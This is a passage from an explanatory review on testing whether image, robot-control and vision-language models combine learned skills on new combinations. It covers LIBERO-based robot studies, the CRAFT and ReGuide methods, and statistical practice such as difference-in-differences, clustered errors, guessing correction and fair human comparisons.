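It is also unclear which model combines the concepts in a prompt. Many recent systems use a language model to expand the prompt before generating the image. With expanded prompts, Flux.1-dev's human-rated score on GenEval rose from 73.1% to 95.3%, but the higher score measures the language model and the image generator together.

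### High robot scores on familiar tasks

Some tests of actions do not need a robot. In CompAct, the kitchen-video dataset from *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024), a model predicts the next step in a sequence of cooking activities. That step may combine an action and an object that the model has seen separately in training but not together. Correctly predicting "peel the carrot" does not show that the model could control a robot arm to do it.

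A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained VLA on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through each task. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can check the result exactly.

Many VLAs now score above 95% on LIBERO, but this is weak evidence of composition. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, and only the objects' starting positions change slightly. In one task the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air, and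 when they changed the instruction to "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

They also found a model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. The combined task was new, but it was also longer than either demonstration, so its length could have caused the failures.

Small changes to LIBERO tasks can lower a high score slightly or sharply, depending on what is changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. One VLA in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. The baseline model in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) scored 96.0% with different lighting and 92.9% with different backgrounds, but 51.4% after changes to the robot and 48.2% after changes to the camera. GR00T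 N1.7's score fell from 95.0% to 57.4% in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which uses its own set of changes. Zhou and colleagues report scores as low as zero, mainly after moving objects further or changing the task, but π0.5, a stronger model, still scored 38% in one set of tasks with moved objects.

The baseline's 91.4% for changed instructions does not necessarily show that it follows them. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) explains that this part of LIBERO-Plus only rewords the instruction. A robot that recognises the task from the scene and ignores the words would do very well. More generally, a new camera angle or a dimmer lamp is a new value of a factor, and a robot can cope with it without being able to combine skills.

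### New pairings of object and destination

Three studies tested combinations directly by altering LIBERO, keeping the objects and destinations from the demonstrations but pairing them differently. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) started with six tasks involving three objects and five destinations in a single scene. Nine of the 15 possible pairs were missing, and the researchers chose five of these before testing any model, leaving out pairs that might be physically harder. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, Lu and Peng, 2026) used two sets of new pairings, one from the same group of LIBERO tasks. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one element of a task at a time, such as its destination.

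| Model | New pairs, Yang and colleagues | New pairs, Peng, Lu and Peng | New destination, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| π0 | 2.9% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | | 14.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Each of these models scored at least 86% on the original tasks in the same study. The three groups chose different pairs but got similar results, so the large drop is unlikely to be due to the design of one test. However, scores varied widely between pairs. A variant of π0 called π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88.0% of trials but succeeded in at most 7.3% of trials on each of the other four new pairs.

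When the models failed on new pairs, they often completed a familiar task instead. Told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack, as in one of the demonstrations. In 38.4% of its trials on new pairs, π0.5 completed a familiar task with the right object but the wrong destination. π0 more often chose the right destination but the wrong object, completing a familiar task this way in 48.8% of trials.

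A robot can also pass a test by repeating a familiar task, if its usual actions happen to satisfy the new instruction. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the model GuidedVLA succeeded 71 times on changed tasks, and 50 of those successes were on tasks where this was possible. Running each test with the old instruction would show how many the robot can pass by repeating the familiar task.

### Same scene, different instruction

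Yang and colleagues think the model comes to rely on the camera view instead of the instruction. Suppose the blue cube goes on the blue plate in every demonstration. Once the robot is holding the blue cube, the image alone is enough to predict where the cube will go, so training does little to make the model keep using the instruction.

One test uses a simulated table with four cubes and four plates in the same four colours, which makes 16 cube-plate pairs. The demonstrations cover only the four pairs with matching colours, 50 times each, and the other 12 are kept for the test. Every picking skill and every placing skill therefore appears in training. A second test adds a button to press and has two colours of each object. Its demonstrations cover only all-red and all-blue tasks.

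This split is harsh because the demonstrations cover 25% of the combinations and show each cube with only one plate. They therefore also fit the rule "take the cube to the plate that matches it", so a low score is weak evidence that the model cannot combine the skills. This objection applies less to the new LIBERO pairs, because some of their objects had more than one destination in training.

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues held the scene fixed and changed only the instruction. They took one camera image from the middle of a demonstration in which the robot was picking up the blue cube, and had π0.5 predict the robot's next movements under four instructions, each naming a different cube. After standard fine-tuning, the predicted movements largely overlapped. The same happened with an image from the placing stage and instructions naming four different plates. This is direct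 evidence that the model was not using the instruction at those moments, but two images are too few to establish how common this is.

Their remedy, CRAFT, uses the same manipulation for training. It takes an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to a pair that nobody demonstrated. No recorded movement goes with this new instruction, so CRAFT has to borrow one:

1. If only a later step has changed, the robot should carry on, so the original movement is still the right target.
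2. If the current step has changed, say from the blue cube to the green one, CRAFT finds a demonstration of picking up the green cube.
3. The model forms an internal summary of the required skill from the original image and the new instruction.
4. It has to predict the borrowed movement from this summary together with the visual information from the borrowed demonstration.

The fourth step matters because the same skill needs different movements when the objects are in different places. Success on the held-out combinations was:

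| | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and plate, standard fine-tuning | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Cube and plate, best alternative | 66.5% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Cube and plate, CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| With button, standard fine-tuning | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| With button, best alternative | 21.8% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| With button, CRAFT | 62.6% | 40.7% | 31.9% |

Success on the demonstrated combinations stayed at 94% or higher with CRAFT. On a real robot with cubes and plates, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 trials on held-out pairs after standard fine-tuning and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on familiar pairs.

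The improvement for π0.5 is smaller when measured against the best alternative, which compares the movements predicted with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. This could only help if π0.5 had kept some information about the instruction. Another alternative trained the models on single skills and then gave them the steps one at a time, much like cascaded inference. It reached only 25.7% with π0.5 on cubes and plates, so splitting up the task was not enough.

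CRAFT's altered instructions come from the held-out combinations, so the model practises on the wording of the test tasks, paired with images of the same kind of scene. It never sees the tasks demonstrated, so "undemonstrated" describes these combinations better than "unseen". Yang and colleagues could leave a few combinations out of the altered instructions too and see whether the model still succeeds on them. They also chose the saved version of each model that did best on the test itself, which somewhat inflates every method's score.

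Most of GR00T N1.7's successes in the button test came from two of the six held-out combinations. In both, the plate and the button had the same colour, so the last two steps had occurred together in training. Its 31.9% score may therefore partly reflect adding a new first step to a familiar pair of steps.

### Finding the target and making the movement

A robot that puts the bottle on the rack has moved perfectly well, only to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues separate the two abilities with

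$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right target}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{right target})$$

Their system, ReGuide, leaves the VLA unchanged and tracks where the arm is heading. If the arm is moving towards the wrong object, ReGuide moves it close to the right one, to a position where grasps usually began in the demonstrations. The VLA then takes over again.

| | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed tasks with ReGuide |
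|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% | 70.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% | 69.1% |

Half of the changed tasks have a new destination or target object. The others either use an object the robot never handled in the demonstrations or take place in another scene, so the averages don't measure only new pairings.

These figures do not show that π0.5 can combine skills 94.5% of the time on its own, because ReGuide supplies the missing part of the composition, much as in oracle inference. ReGuide identifies the object the instruction refers to and gets the exact positions from the simulator. With positions estimated from what the robot could perceive, π0.5 scored 87.5%. ReGuide also corrects some movements after the VLA takes over. Without those corrections, π0.5 scored 84.6% with exact positions.

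Two further experiments suggest that the movement skill was intact. In one, Zhang and colleagues moved the arm near the right object once, then let π0.5 act without further help. It grasped the object in 95.8% of trials on eight changed tasks, compared with 64.5% without the initial move. In the other, they kept ReGuide but replaced the VLA's own movements near the object with a simple routine that lowered the gripper and closed it. Success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5% to 38.1%, so the higher success rate also depended on the VLA's own movements.

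On a real arm, π0.5 alone succeeded in 7 of 80 trials with new pairings, and with ReGuide it succeeded in 73 of 80. The CRAFT and ReGuide results both indicate that much of the failure lies in choosing the target. ReGuide chooses the target for the model, so only CRAFT, which trains the model to choose better, can show that a VLA has learned to compose.

The results of Peng, Lu and Peng raise a similar problem. They blended π0's internal representations of two familiar tasks, shifting gradually from one to the other as the robot moved. This raised success on one set of new pairings from 16.0% to 85.0% without retraining. The model could evidently already make the necessary movements, but someone had to choose which two tasks to blend. The researchers then trained π0.5 on recordings of successful blended runs, and it reached 95.6%. The pairings were no longer held out, so this score measures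 how well π0.5 learned them from artificial demonstrations.

### How new is a robot's new task?

In all of these experiments, the fine-tuning demonstrations lacked the tested pairings, but the models' earlier robot data may have included similar ones. That could be one reason π0.5, which was trained on more varied data, did better than π0 on the altered LIBERO tasks. It cannot explain the gains from CRAFT or ReGuide, because those comparisons start from the same pretrained models.

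A company may show its robot carrying out an instruction that it says the robot was never trained on. If the training data are private, an outsider cannot tell whether the combination is new or whether someone demonstrated it in a slightly different kitchen. It would help if the company listed the demonstrated tasks that involved the same objects and reported the total number of attempts, including failures. The company could also leave the scene exactly as it was and let a visitor choose a different instruction.

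## What comparisons and statistics make a claim about composition credible?

It is tempting to treat a high score on unseen combinations as proof that a model can combine skills, and a drop from seen to unseen combinations as proof that it can't. Neither follows, because the two sets of questions may differ in other ways:

| What differs | How it can hide a failure to combine | How it can look like one |
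|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | The unseen pictures contain fewer objects | The unseen pictures contain more objects |
| Odd-looking images | A purple banana stands out, so it is easy to find | The image generator drew the purple banana badly |
| Guessing | The unseen questions have two options and the seen ones four | The unseen questions have four options and the seen ones two |
| Rare parts | The unseen combinations use the most common colours | The unseen combinations use colours that were rare in training |

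Psychologists who study language have the same problem. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that if the sentences in one condition happen to be less predictable, people read them more slowly, and researchers may attribute the difference to whatever they were studying. Unequal predictability can also hide a real effect. The usual remedy, according to *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*, is to make the conditions as similar as possible except in the process of interest.

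### The matched comparison

A credible test of composition compares seen and unseen combinations whose parts were equally common in training. The pictures should come from the same source and contain the same number of objects, and the questions should have the same length and answer format. *COGITAO* (2025) meets some of these conditions with puzzles in which a model applies a sequence of transformations to objects on a grid. Every puzzle in its composition tests has two objects on a 20 × 20 grid, and the unseen sequences are as long as those in training. Each experiment has 1,000 test items with seen sequences and 1,000 with unseen ones.

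Each picture should also come with questions that need only one of the skills. If the unseen pictures are blurrier, scores on these questions will fall too, and the researcher can subtract that fall from the fall on questions that combine skills. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Testers can also control for the difficulty of the scene. *CompoSET* (2026) pairs each picture with several altered versions, each of which changes one thing, such as a colour or a relation. Because these versions share a scene, testers can tell whether the scene or the change is hard. But an altered picture may still show something common on the web, so this method doesn't control for whether the model has seen the combination before.

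### A loss of six points, seven points or nothing

Suppose accuracy on combined questions falls from 84% on seen combinations to 66% on unseen ones. On the same pictures, accuracy on single-skill questions falls from 92% to 80%. In percentage points, the remaining difference is

$$(84-66)-(92-80)=6$$

On a ratio scale, single-skill accuracy on unseen combinations is 80/92, or 87%, of what it was on seen ones. If combined accuracy had fallen in the same proportion, it would be 73.0%, so the model is 7 points short. Other reasonable methods remove the shortfall:

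| Method | Expected combined accuracy | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 72.0% | −6.0 points |
| Ratio | 73.0% | −7.0 points |
| Odds | 64.6% | +1.4 points |
| Ratio, with two skills that both get worse | 63.5% | +2.5 points |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They fall from 11.5 to 4 on the single-skill questions and from 5.25 to 1.94 on the combined ones, a slightly smaller proportional fall. The last row assumes that a combined question needs two skills, that accuracy on each falls from 92% to 80%, and that errors are independent. Accuracy on the combined questions is then multiplied by 80/92 twice, and the weaker skills explain the whole drop.

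A researcher who chose the method after seeing the results could therefore report either a failure of composition or no failure. Researchers have to choose the method, and give a reason for it, before they see the results. Multiplying makes sense where the assumptions of the product baseline hold. If the aim is to find out how many extra mistakes users will see, percentage points are a reasonable choice.

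Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the assumption behind difference-in-differences holds on every scale only under quite restrictive conditions. Outside those conditions, they recommend justifying the particular scale. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, give an example from memory research in which people's recall of words falls over time by 0.16 after thorough learning and by 0.30 after brief learning. Memory strength could still have fallen equally in both groups if recall is not linear in memory strength, so a claim about memory strength needs more evidence than the recall scores. Similarly, "accuracy fell by 6 points more" can be true even if the ability to combine skills did not get worse.

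Statisticians call a difference like this removable if it disappears on some transformed scale, as *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) explains. Testers can avoid the problem by using harder single-skill questions to bring those scores inside the range of the combined scores. If single-skill accuracy had fallen from 82% to 78% while combined accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, the combined score would have fallen further on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, because its fall spans the whole single-skill range.

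### Uncertainty from the items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent questions is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 7B model that Li and colleagues trained with RL scored 31.2% on 500 combined questions with images. Its standard error is

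$$\sqrt{\frac{0.312\times0.688}{500}}\approx0.021$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4 points, from 27.1% to 35.3%.

The version trained to describe the image before answering scored 28.0%. If the two versions had answered separate samples of questions, the margin of error on the 3.2-point difference would be 5.7 points. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because some questions are hard for both. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 4.0 points, still larger than the difference.

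A difference between differences is even less certain, because it combines the errors of four scores. In the hypothetical example, if each score is based on 500 independent items, this difference is 6 points with a margin of error of 6.7. Asking the single-skill and combined questions about the same pictures reduces the margin here too. If results on the two kinds of question have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 4.8 points.

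### Uncertainty from the combinations

These margins assume that the questions are independent. But 500 questions about unseen combinations may involve only ten combinations, with 50 pictures of each. If a model cannot handle purple cones, it will probably get most questions about them wrong, so the fiftieth picture adds little information.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. When all the groups are the same size, the adjustment is simple. If there are m items per combination and the correlation between items from the same combination is ρ, then n items are worth about

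$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a score of 31.2% on 500 items has these margins:

| Combinations | Items for each | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 278 | 5.4 points |
| 25 | 20 | 104 | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 46 | 13.3 points |

The last margin is somewhat too small, because the 1.96 rule is unreliable with only ten groups. Making more pictures of the same ten combinations would hardly help, since even 50,000 pictures would give less precision than 50 independent ones.

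Brain researchers made a similar mistake by showing many people the same few faces or words. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) found that ignoring differences between the stimuli inflated test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets they studied. In their simulations, adding participants without adding stimuli made the inflation worse.

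An average over a few combinations can also mislead by hiding large differences between them. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), the image generator MaskGIT scored 85.6% on seen combinations and 39.5% on new ones. The 39.5% combines 52.4% on one level of novelty with 0.7% on a harder one.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set they represent. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. If a designer tests all 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, a claim about those combinations needs no allowance for sampling error in the choice of combinations, but a claim about colours and shapes in general does.

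### Uncertainty from training

The random seed adds uncertainty too. At 50% coverage of positions and rotations, the small generators that Sethi and colleagues trained got the rotation right in an average of 73.8% of pictures of held-out combinations. The standard deviation across six runs was 28.8 points, so the average has a 95% margin of error of about 30 points. At 75% coverage, all six runs scored 100%.

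An average and a standard deviation may also describe the runs badly. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on arrows, and outside the training range the models fell into three groups: four had average errors below 2°, three from 8° to 15°, and three above 30°. Showing every run is more informative.

If the three sources of error are independent, the variance of an average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{combination}}}{C}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}$$

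for N items, C combinations and S training runs. Suppose the ten combinations in the table come with three training runs, and the runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin is then about 17.5 points with 500 items and 17.2 points with 5,000. The money would be better spent on more combinations and more runs.

A claim that RL teaches composition better than SFT needs several training runs, because it is about the training methods. A single run is enough when the claim is only about one released model, since users get that particular model.

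When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader adds error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, partly because they ignored this choice. In a safety test, differences between graders made up 43.8% of the variance. Adding more items doesn't reduce this error, but averaging over several graders does.

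Paraphrases of the same question are not independent items, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

### Correcting for guessing

If a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random, a score s corresponds to knowing a share

$$\frac{s-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

of the answers. Suppose a model scores 84% on seen combinations with two options and 76% on unseen ones with four. Both scores correspond to knowing 68% of the answers, so the 8-point drop comes entirely from the format.

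The correction also changes the size of a difference when all the questions have the same format. If every question in the hypothetical example has four options, the remaining 6 points become 8. Researchers who use a ratio scale should correct for guessing before they divide, because the number of lucky guesses does not fall in proportion to the model's knowledge.

Models don't always guess at random. One that answers "yellow" for any banana when it is unsure can score below chance on purple ones, and the formula then gives a negative share of known answers. A blind baseline for each set can reveal this preference. Using the same options for both sets, with the right answer equally often in each position, reduces the problem.

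### Repeated comparisons and claims of no difference

A researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the margin of error on 31.2% grows from about 4 points to about 6. Researchers can avoid most of this widening by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles these corrections as well as paired and clustered comparisons.

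Choosing the best saved version of a model by its test score is also a repeated comparison. If ten equally good versions had independent errors on 500 items, the best would score about 3 percentage points above its true accuracy on average. Versions from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is probably smaller.

Finding no significant difference does not show that a model handles seen and unseen combinations equally well. Suppose it scores 84% on seen combinations and 82% on unseen ones, with 500 independent items in each set. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 6.7, so the result cannot rule out a loss of 5 points, which might be large enough to matter. To support a claim of equality, researchers should set a limit on the difference beforehand and show that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument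 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A test of composition could similarly compare two random halves of the seen combinations, and if the method often reported a loss there, it would be faulty.

### Does the score measure composition?

A precise score can still lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Its recommendations include measuring the parts of an ability separately and checking the effect of a strict answer format.

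*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For composition, one could compare a test that combines reading with arithmetic and a test that combines hearing with spatial judgement. If some models do better on both than their separate skills predict, the tests may share an ability to combine skills. There is no need to assume such an ability when the separate scores already account for the combined ones.

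Agreement between two tests is weak evidence on its own. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the weight of a stack of identical blocks rises with its height, but a scale and a ruler measure different things. Similarly, larger models might do better on both tests for reasons unrelated to combining skills. A test that changes only the combination is more convincing. *CompoSET* does this with pictures, and all 22 CLIP-style models tested on it scored at or below chance, although they had scored well on earlier benchmarks. This suggests that the earlier scores depended partly on something other than composition.

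### Comparing models with people

Human scores depend heavily on how people take the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions, mostly with two answer options, from ten image benchmarks under four conditions. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. They got 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

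Published human scores rarely come with such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 benchmark reports, and about half had no human score. Only one mentioned a time limit. On V*, a test of small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the slow condition got 60.6%. The formats and item selection differed, and people may not have been able to see the details on a fixed-size screen.

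A fair comparison between a model and people gives both the same instructions, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends stating the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and how much time they had.

### Must people find both sets equally easy?

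Equal human scores on the seen and unseen sets suggest that the unseen pictures are clear and the questions make sense. The two sets could still differ in difficulty for a model, because different things are hard for people and for models. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models on a science test, a question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the question writers' ratings. In *HumanVQA*, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong in the slow condition.

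Unequal human scores do not invalidate the comparison either, since people's own experience may also make them slower or less accurate with a purple banana. Subtracting the human drop from the model's drop would assume that both have the same cause, and would again raise the problem of choosing a scale.

Researchers who control the training data have a better option, which is to swap the sets, much like shifting the held-out cells of a grid. Suppose model 1 trains on the combinations in set A and model 2 on those in set B. Both then take both tests:

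| | Pictures from set A | Pictures from set B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, trained on A | 84% | 66% |
| Model 2, trained on B | 78% | 72% |

Scores on each set of pictures are only 6 points lower when its combinations are unseen (84 − 78 and 72 − 66). Model 1's scores alone show an 18-point gap, but the other 12 points arise because set B is harder. This conclusion doesn't require human scores, but it does require several training runs, since one model could have turned out better than the other by chance.

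Nobody can do this with a finished web-trained model, so human scores are more useful there. At a minimum, people with enough time should be able to answer nearly all the items in both sets. If they can't, the items may be ambiguous or the pictures faulty. Single-skill questions are a better control than equal human scores, because they measure difficulty for the model itself.

### Matching the claim to the design

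| Study design | Strongest claim it supports | Facts to report |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual combinations, secret training data | The model can answer these items | How the testers chose the items; number of attempts; blind baseline |
| Seen and unseen combinations, not matched | Accuracy differs between these two sets | The exposure measure; part frequencies; answer formats |
| Matched sets with single-skill questions | This model loses more on new combinations than its separate skills explain, on the stated scale | The scale and when the researchers chose it; all four scores; number of items and combinations; clustered errors |
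| Matched sets with a limit set in advance | Any extra loss on new combinations is smaller than the limit | The limit and the reason for it; the full interval |
| Swapped training sets and several seeds | This training method does or does not generalise to new combinations in this grid | Coverage; which combinations were missing from each run; the result of every run; how the researchers chose the saved versions |
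| The same result across several grids with different skills | This kind of model tends to combine skills well or badly | How the researchers chose the grids; results for each one, including failures; corrections for repeated comparisons |
| Models and people under the same conditions | The model does better or worse than these people on these items | Number and recruitment of participants; viewing time; question order; image size; tools |
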